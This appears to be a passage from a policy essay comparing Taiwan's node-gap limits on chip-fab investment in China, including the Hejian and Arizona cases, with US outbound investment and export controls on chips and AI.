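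Requiring fabs in China to stay one generation behind those in Taiwan gives a company a reason to build its newest fabs in Taiwan first, as the government wanted. But the rule takes no account of what Chinese foundries can already make. It denies them almost nothing if they have nearly caught up, but if they are four generations behind Taiwan, it admits technology three generations better than theirs. That was closer to the situation in 2016, when SMIC had only recently begun making 28 nm chips and TSMC's Nanjing fab brought in a process that no Chinese foundry had. TSMC kept full ownership of the fab, which offered some protection, but it still had to train local engineers.

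After Ma left office in 2016 the government became more concerned with security. Lin's *Taiwan to tighten reviews on semiconductor and LCD tech transfer to China* (DIGITIMES, December 2021) reported that officials wanted to examine deals before companies signed them. In 2022 the Investment Commission let UMC pay 4.858 billion yuan to buy out its Chinese partners in a Xiamen fab that was making 28 nm and 40/55 nm chips. The commission told UMC to guard against Chinese theft and military use of the technology and to carry out NT$130 billion of planned investment in Taiwan, according to the financial news site Anue (鉅亨網).

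In December 2023 the government added a fixed threshold of a different kind when it published a list of "national core key technologies", which included making chips at 14 nm and below. Stealing trade secrets in these technologies for a foreign power carries heavier penalties under the National Security Act. TSMC's 16 nm process in Nanjing is just outside this threshold.

### The same idea applied to America

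These limits all concerned China. For investments in other countries, Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation had required approval only above NT$1.5 billion (about US$46 million). The legislature rewrote the article in April 2025, a month after TSMC announced it would raise its planned investment in the United States to US$165 billion.

The new version lets the ministry require approval according to the country, industry, technology or amount involved. Lee (2025), in *Corporate Double Exposure*, sets out the grounds on which the ministry can refuse an investment or attach conditions:

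- It would harm Taiwan's national interests.
- It would harm the development of the economy.
- It would affect the government's ability to keep to international agreements.
- The applicant has broken labour law and caused a major dispute that remains unresolved.

The first two grounds are very broad. According to legislative documents, the purpose was to prevent outflows of critical technology that could weaken Taiwan's industries. The chip rules of 2002 had the same purpose.

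According to Lee and Li, fines for different breaches follow two scales, one from NT$50,000 to NT$1 million and the other from NT$500,000 to NT$10 million. The maximum is about US$300,000, which is small for a company building fabs that cost billions. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' power to refuse an investment, or to order a company to correct or withdraw one it has already made, is a more serious threat. It is not clear how soon companies will face either. The president promulgated the amendment on 7 May 2025, but under the text in the ministry's *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), the Cabinet decides when Article 22 and the penalties take effect, and it was to wait for the detailed regulations.

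The amendment does not mention process nodes. The node gap for fabs outside China comes from officials' statements, which differ. *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad* (Tom's Hardware) quotes a government statement that private businesses should make their own decisions about where to produce. *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US* (heise online) reports that when the amendment passed, Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed that it was essentially about TSMC and an "N minus 1" rule, which means that fabs abroad must stay one generation behind the newest in Taiwan.

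In December 2025 a deputy science minister, Faa-Jeng Lin, told the legislature that the rule was N-2, a lag of two generations. According to TVBS News' *Legislator questions Taiwan's technology export safeguards* (2025), he said TSMC could take its 1.6 nm technology abroad only if it had developed a 1.2 or 1.4 nm process in Taiwan. His example is ambiguous because, if each of these counts as a generation, 1.6 nm is two generations behind 1.2 nm but only one behind 1.4 nm. Tom's Hardware noted that the rule could keep fabs abroad two or four years behind Taiwan, depending on how generations are counted.

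The difference between N-1 and N-2 affects when TSMC can make newer chips in Arizona. Its first fab there uses its 4 nm and 5 nm processes, which belong to the same generation. At the end of 2025 the newest process in Taiwan was 2 nm, so that fab was two generations behind and met both versions of the rule. A 3 nm fab would have met N-1, but under N-2 it would have had to wait until Taiwan had a process one generation newer than 2 nm.

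By late 2026 N-2 was still more of a principle than a threshold set in statute. In July, after TSMC announced another US$100 billion of investment in the United States, the Cabinet said only that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). A gap of one generation would satisfy that promise, though N-2 calls for two.

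The ministry has meanwhile kept approving TSMC's investments in the United States, including US$20 billion for its Arizona subsidiary on 2 July 2026. By September it had approved US$44 billion since December 2020, out of a plan that had grown to US$265 billion, Focus Taiwan reported in *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is about 17% of the plan, so the ministry will have many more chances to set conditions. It may find it hard to refuse an investment, though, because Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence.

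The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, has been playing down the risk. In October President Trump said that the United States would control half of the world's chip capacity. Kung replied that Taiwan would still have 70% to 80% of high-end capacity in 2035, according to the broadcaster SETN (三立新聞網).

### Jobs and market share

Job forecasts made in 2002 ranged from a loss of 18,000 jobs to a small gain. The ministry's own figures, which Liu reports, look much better than the pessimists expected. Between 2003 and 2015, TSMC added 20,170 jobs in Taiwan and 2,663 in mainland China. Taiwan's share of the world foundry market rose to 73% in 2014, apparently from 67% in 2008.

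The ministry published these figures to defend a further relaxation, and TSMC was the industry's most successful company, so they probably make the policy look more successful than it was. They are also a poor test of the forecasts, because the pessimists feared that companies would move a whole series of 8-inch fabs by 2005, and by then only TSMC had moved one. The Taiwanese jobs came from new fabs, as the government had hoped when it made 12-inch production a condition. But TSMC had strong reasons to build those fabs in Taiwan anyway.

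It is also hard to say how much business the limits prevented. China provided only 8% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2015, according to Li, despite Morris Chang's hopes for that market in 2002. The limits may have kept that share down, or TSMC may have needed fabs in China less than Chang had argued, because most of its customers were elsewhere and it could ship chips from Taiwan.

### SMIC and the other open routes

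SMIC was the largest gap in the policy. Richard Chang, an engineer who had run a Taiwanese foundry until TSMC bought it, founded the company in Shanghai in 2000. He hired engineers from Taiwan, licensed technology from foreign chipmakers and raised money from investors abroad. Taiwan's limits on investment by its own companies did very little to stop any of this.

TSMC had more success in the American courts. It sued SMIC in 2003 for stealing trade secrets, and SMIC settled for US$175 million in 2005. After a second case, SMIC paid another US$200 million and gave TSMC some of its shares. The first settlement was more than a thousand times the fine that Taiwan's government imposed on UMC over Hejian. The SMIC and UMC cases involved different conduct, but a company thinking of taking Taiwanese technology to China had more to fear from a TSMC lawsuit than from the ministry.

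Contracting is another way round the rules, because a Taiwanese company can help build a Chinese fab without buying shares in it. In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that four Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip plants in Shenzhen linked to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company under American sanctions. The Control Yuan investigated and published its findings in March 2025. The companies had fitted out interiors and installed wastewater and chemical supply systems. They said they had not supplied restricted equipment, and one pointed out that it had won its contract before the United States blacklisted the customer.

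The Control Yuan also listed theft, the poaching of engineers, Chinese investment in Taiwanese companies and takeovers through third countries. It found the rules on sensitive technology scattered across six groups of laws. One expert told it that Taiwan's export controls covered technology connected with particular goods but not pure know-how or important data. The government had twice tried and failed to pass a broader law on sensitive technology, because the drafts covered too much and industry objected.

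Taiwan is now tightening its export controls. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry plans to match an American rule covering goods made abroad with US technology. The change should make it harder to send advanced chips and AI servers to China through Taiwan, but it will not stop engineers from changing jobs.

### Why Taiwan stayed ahead

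Taiwan's lead grew over time. SMIC was making 90 nm chips in 2005, about a year after TSMC. It reached 28 nm in about 2015, four years after TSMC, and 14 nm in late 2019, roughly four years after TSMC's comparable 16 nm process. Its 7 nm chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, five years after TSMC began making such chips in volume.

The gap between TSMC and SMIC widened most between 2005 and 2015, while Taiwan was raising the ceiling, which makes it harder to credit the limits for TSMC's lead. American export controls help explain why SMIC has struggled since October 2022, when the United States began requiring licences for exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Older restrictions on equipment may have contributed to the earlier widening, but they can't explain all of it. A more likely cause is that each new node became harder and more expensive to develop.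 This favoured TSMC, which had more customers to pay for research and a dense cluster of suppliers and engineers around its fabs in Taiwan.

The display panel industry supports the same conclusion. Taiwan also restricted its panel makers in China, and the 2010 rules still required their most advanced plants there to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. But by 2015 the government was describing the industry as a warning. Shen, who was trying to relax the controls, blamed them, though Chinese subsidies may have mattered more. Either way, the one-generation gap did not save an industry that lacked TSMC's other advantages.

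The limits may still have had an effect. Taiwan never allowed a company to take its newest process to China, so nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. TSMC might have built a more advanced fab in Nanjing, and some of its engineers might have left for Chinese competitors. But TSMC said from the start that its research would stay in Taiwan, and it opened the Nanjing fab with an older process than the gap allowed. In China, the rule mostly required TSMC to do what it already wanted to do. Arizona is a harder test because the American government wants the newest technology there and TSMC has large customers nearby who would buy it.

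## Taiwan's rules beside the US controls on chips and AI, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, members of Congress proposed the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, under which officials would have reviewed American investments in China one at a time, much as Taiwan had done with chip fabs since 2002. Some people called this a "reverse CFIUS", after the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments in American companies. Congress never passed the bill. The rules the United States adopted instead ban some investments and leave investors to work out which ones.

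### The US rules

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) reports that some members of Congress had wanted to regulate outbound investment since 2016. Business pressure helped to weaken or remove the outbound investment provisions proposed for a 2018 law, and Congress reformed export controls instead. President Biden then ordered an outbound programme in Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, and the Treasury's rule under it took effect on 2 January 2025.

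The rule applies to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone in the United States. Whether they may invest depends mainly on what the Chinese company does. These are the main thresholds in the text that the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) published:

| Chinese company's activity | Investment banned | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Making logic chips | 16/14 nm or finer, or any non-planar transistors | Older processes |
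| Making NAND memory | 128 layers or more | Fewer layers |
| Making DRAM memory | 18 nm half-pitch or finer | Coarser processes |
| Designing chips | At or above a performance limit taken from US export controls | Other chips |
| Developing AI, by training | More than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations |
| Developing AI, by use | Solely designed, or intended, for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Designed for such use among others, or intended for cybersecurity or controlling robots |

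A non-planar transistor rises above the chip's surface, a design that most chipmakers adopted at 16 or 14 nm. The rule also bans investment in companies that develop chip-design software or machines for making chips in volume. If a Chinese company is on one of several US blacklists, the ban extends to deals that would otherwise only require notifying the US government.

The AI thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes:

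10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 290,000 chip-days

That is 10,000 chips running for 29 days. A hundred chips could reach the notice threshold in the same time, so the rule can cover a fairly small developer.

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a new rule under the Act, which would ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, whatever its size or purpose. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) calls this significantly more restrictive than the present tiers. The proposal also adds biotechnology. On chips, Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports new bans covering high-bandwidth memory and a duty to give notice of investments in equipment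 for older processes. Comments are due by 7 December, and the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue a final rule. The 2025 rule stays in force until then, according to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

### Who cites Taiwan

Lee calls Taiwan's 2002 guidelines a precedent for Taiwan's own 2025 statute. She points to Article 3 of the guidelines, which sends certain investments in strategic technology to a task force that may include the national security agencies. Citing an earlier article by Victor Crochet and Weihuan Zhou, she says Taiwan has long combined national security with industrial policy in this field. She also thinks companies should learn from Taiwan, whose new system could become a testing ground for approval at officials' discretion.

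None of this shows that Taiwan influenced the United States. The Congressional Research Service traces the US programme to arguments in Congress about CFIUS and export controls, and does not mention Taiwan. Its account of the programme's history is only two pages long, so the omission is weak evidence. But Congress also did not enact the bill that most resembled Taiwan's system, which would be odd if Taiwan had been the model.

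Taiwan's rules could still come to matter in US law. The Treasury can exempt certain transactions involving a country that addresses similar security risks itself, if it thinks that country's measures are likely to be adequate. Before exempting transactions involving Taiwan on this basis, US officials would have to judge whether its limits work.

### Permission against bans and notices

A Taiwanese company needs permission before it invests in a Chinese fab, so the ministry can ask for something in return. In 2002 it asked for a 12-inch fab in Taiwan. The US Treasury has much less bargaining power. An American investor can notify it up to 30 days after completing a deal and may receive only an acknowledgement. Treasury officials can use the notices to see where money has gone, but they have no chance to set terms.

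An investor can ask the Treasury to exempt a deal in the national interest. The Treasury can attach binding conditions to the exemption, and may consider supply chains, defence production and America's technological leadership. A chipmaker could presumably offer to build a new fab in the United States in return. This comes close to Taiwan's system, but the Treasury does not have to grant an exemption.

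In Taiwan the ministry decides whether an application meets the rules, while American investors have to decide for themselves and take the risk of being wrong. The US rule generally applies only if the investor knows the relevant facts, but "knowledge" includes what a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed, so an investor can't escape the rule by not asking how a Chinese start-up trained its model.

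The two governments also deal with different investors. Under Taiwan's chip rules, only wafer manufacturers can apply, and few companies have ever qualified. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 notices in the programme's first 21 months, from investors including venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individuals. That is fewer than five a month, so officials could probably have reviewed these deals one by one. But a full review system would also have had to handle the banned deals and applications from investors who applied just to be safe.

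### The two kinds of threshold

Taiwan measures its node gap from the investor's best process at home, while the US thresholds depend on what the Chinese company makes. If TSMC were American, the US rule would have banned its 16 nm fab in Nanjing, which Taiwan allowed. Taiwan is stricter in other cases. Under a one-generation gap, a company whose best process was 28 nm could not build a 28 nm fab in China, but an American company building the same fab would only have to notify the Treasury.

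Like Taiwan's fixed ceiling of 2002, a limit on training operations gets stricter over time, because developers tend to use more computing power. But it also gets looser, because better methods let them train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Treasury must reassess the AI thresholds periodically, and it now proposes to drop them. Rhodium Group interprets this as recognizing that AI is moving too fast for one benchmark to identify advanced models.

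In AI, the United States is moving from a ceiling to a ban, the opposite of Taiwan's path. A limit set a fixed number of generations behind the leading edge would be hard to apply to AI in any case, because AI developers number their models as they like, whereas chipmakers roughly agree on names for their process generations.

### What the controls are for

Taiwan limited chip factory investment in China to keep jobs and its technology lead. Congress wrote the COINS Act to stop American investment from helping the militaries and surveillance systems of foreign adversaries. Taiwan could therefore count a new 12-inch fab in Hsinchu as a success even if China's chipmakers were catching up, while by the Act's standard a new American fab would count as one only if the controls also slowed China down.

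In practice, the aims of the Taiwanese and US rules overlap. Opponents of Taiwan's 2002 decision also worried about security, and American politicians also talk about staying ahead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that a new export rule would help protect America's lead in "the AI race".

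The biggest difference is probably what each country can withhold. In 2002 Taiwan's two big foundries had expertise that few other companies had. American investors mostly have money, which China can also get elsewhere. Executive Order 14105 addresses this by citing the intangible benefits that come with American investment, such as managerial help and contacts.

Hejian helps test this argument because its money and know-how came from different places. The money, from investors such as the American chip company Xilinx, seems to have been easier to replace, while UMC's help was valuable enough for Hejian to offer shares in return. That supports the order's focus on what investors bring besides money. The present US rule would still have let Xilinx invest, though, and required only a notice to the Treasury, because Hejian's 0.18-micron process is far older than 16 nm.

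### A Hejian-style deal by an American company

In a hypothetical case, an American chipmaker helps set up a fab in Suzhou today. It gives the new company advice, lets its own engineers leave to work there and sends it customers, and the founder promises to give the chipmaker shares later. The answers below depend on whether the fab makes 14 nm or 28 nm chips, and the answers on export controls are tentative.

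| Part of the deal | Investment rule | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Oral promise of shares, with no number | Probably not covered yet | Not covered |
| Shares handed over later | Banned at 14 nm, notice at 28 nm | Not covered |
| Help with planning the fab | Possibly covered | Probably need a licence at 14 nm |
| Engineers who leave and receive shares as pay | Exempt | Americans probably need a licence at 14 nm |
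| Process data | Not covered by itself | Licence needed if the technology is controlled |
| General advice on management and sales | Not covered by itself | Probably not covered at 28 nm |
| Customers' orders | Not covered | Mostly not covered |

The promise of shares is the hardest part of the UMC case to fit under the US rule. The rule covers a "contingent equity interest", meaning a financial interest that can turn into shares or gives a right to acquire them, and an oral promise that names no amount probably gives no such right. Once the company receives the shares, the case is much simpler than it was in Taiwan, where a court had to treat UMC's management knowledge as "specialised technology" to find that it had invested. Under the US rule, acquiring the shares is enough, whatever the company gave in exchange.

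The rule might apply as early as the planning of the fab, because it covers the "development of operations" in China that the American company knows will result in a new chipmaker there. Leasing the site would almost certainly count, but it is less clear that sending advice by email would.

If Frank Yu, Hejian's founder and main backer, was an American citizen, the US rule would cover his investment even though he made it through offshore companies. Taiwan's courts never managed to question him.

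The rule also forbids actions taken to evade its bans. Robert Tsao wrote that UMC had put nothing in writing partly because the government allowed neither investment nor technology transfer. A similar statement from an American chairman would be evidence of evasion under the US rule, at least if the fab made 14 nm chips. The rule doesn't ban investment in a 28 nm fab, but failing to notify the Treasury of it would be a violation.

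Penalties are much heavier too. The maximum civil fine is about US$250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a stake worth US$110 million, the book value of UMC's 15%:

2 × 110,000,000 = 220,000,000

This is about 1,400 times what Taiwan's ministry fined UMC. The Treasury can also force the company to sell the shares, and a deliberate violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

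A company can easily avoid the investment rule by charging a cash fee for its advice instead of taking shares. Only export controls would then apply. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out to control the activities of Americans as well as goods. The export controls would probably cover most of the help given to a 14 nm fab. Ordinary experience of running an older fab, which was much of what UMC gave Hejian, would probably fall under neither set of rules.

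The COINS Act lets the Treasury, after consulting Congress and the public, cover other kinds of transaction that contribute to a rival's military or surveillance capabilities. The Treasury could use this power to cover paid advice, but it would then have to distinguish harmful know-how from ordinary consulting, which Taiwan's ministry found difficult with UMC.

### From fabs to AI

Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, quote Craig Singleton of the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who makes a case for controlling investment in AI as well as chips. He argues that capital can speed up military capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can. If he is right, Taiwan's trouble with Hejian is relevant to AI, because an American AI company could also trade advice and researchers for a promise of shares.

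Fabs are unusually easy to control because they take years to build and everyone can see where they are. TSMC could not move its machines to Shanghai until the ministry let them leave Taiwan. By contrast, AI developers can copy model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to another country in hours. Taiwan failed to prove who was behind Hejian even though the fab was visible, which suggests that tracing the ownership of an AI start-up would also be difficult.

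A company can also move, as the Chinese AI start-up Manus did when it relocated to Singapore. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment in Manus by the American firm Benchmark Capital. The proposed rule would cover companies whose main business activities are in China, or whose management a Chinese person can direct, wherever they are registered. It would be more effective against companies that only changed where they are registered than against those whose founders and researchers had left China.

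Taiwan's rules and the US controls differ less on the movement of researchers. No investment rule stopped UMC's engineers from leaving for Hejian, and the US rule has the same gap because it exempts shares that an individual receives as pay.

A Chinese developer can also train a model by renting American chips in a third country, without taking any American investment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that cloud computing has made this increasingly possible ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The bureau responded with an export rule, in force since 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing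 power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for such chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exclusion for some American-owned users.

This suggests that a data centre is AI's closest equivalent to a fab. Both are large, expensive and full of machines that few companies can make. Training a model above the 10²⁵ threshold takes thousands of chips running for weeks, and someone has to house and power them. Taiwan's experience of controlling machines may therefore be more useful for AI than its experience of controlling investment.

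Another problem with the flat ban on AI investment is its breadth. Rhodium Group says the proposed definition of an AI system covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots and drones. As more products use AI, the ban could come to cover much of China's technology industry. Taiwan's limits in the 1990s were also broad, and many investors evaded them. However, a flat ban means investors don't have to find out how many computing operations a start-up has used.

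### Other countries' investors

American business groups worry that foreign companies will take whatever they give up in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Taiwan's chip executives made the same objection in 2002, and SMIC soon proved them largely right about older chips. The objection should be stronger for American investors, because European funds' money can buy the same AI chips as theirs.

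Defenders of the controls can reply that a good American venture capital firm brings contacts and advice that other investors cannot easily match. This argument applies to active investors but not to someone who only buys a few shares. The US rule largely reflects this distinction by exempting publicly traded shares and some small stakes in funds. But if Singleton is right about capital, these exemptions allow part of what the rule is meant to stop.

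The other response is to get allies to adopt similar rules, as the COINS Act directs the government to try to do. The United States has more influence over them than Taiwan ever had over Japan or Singapore, and Rhodium Group expects it to press trading partners to align their controls with its own. Europe has taken only limited steps so far. Lee notes that the European Commission's January 2025 recommendation is not binding. It encourages governments to collect data on investments in chips, AI and quantum technology, including those made through third countries, but does not require them to block any.
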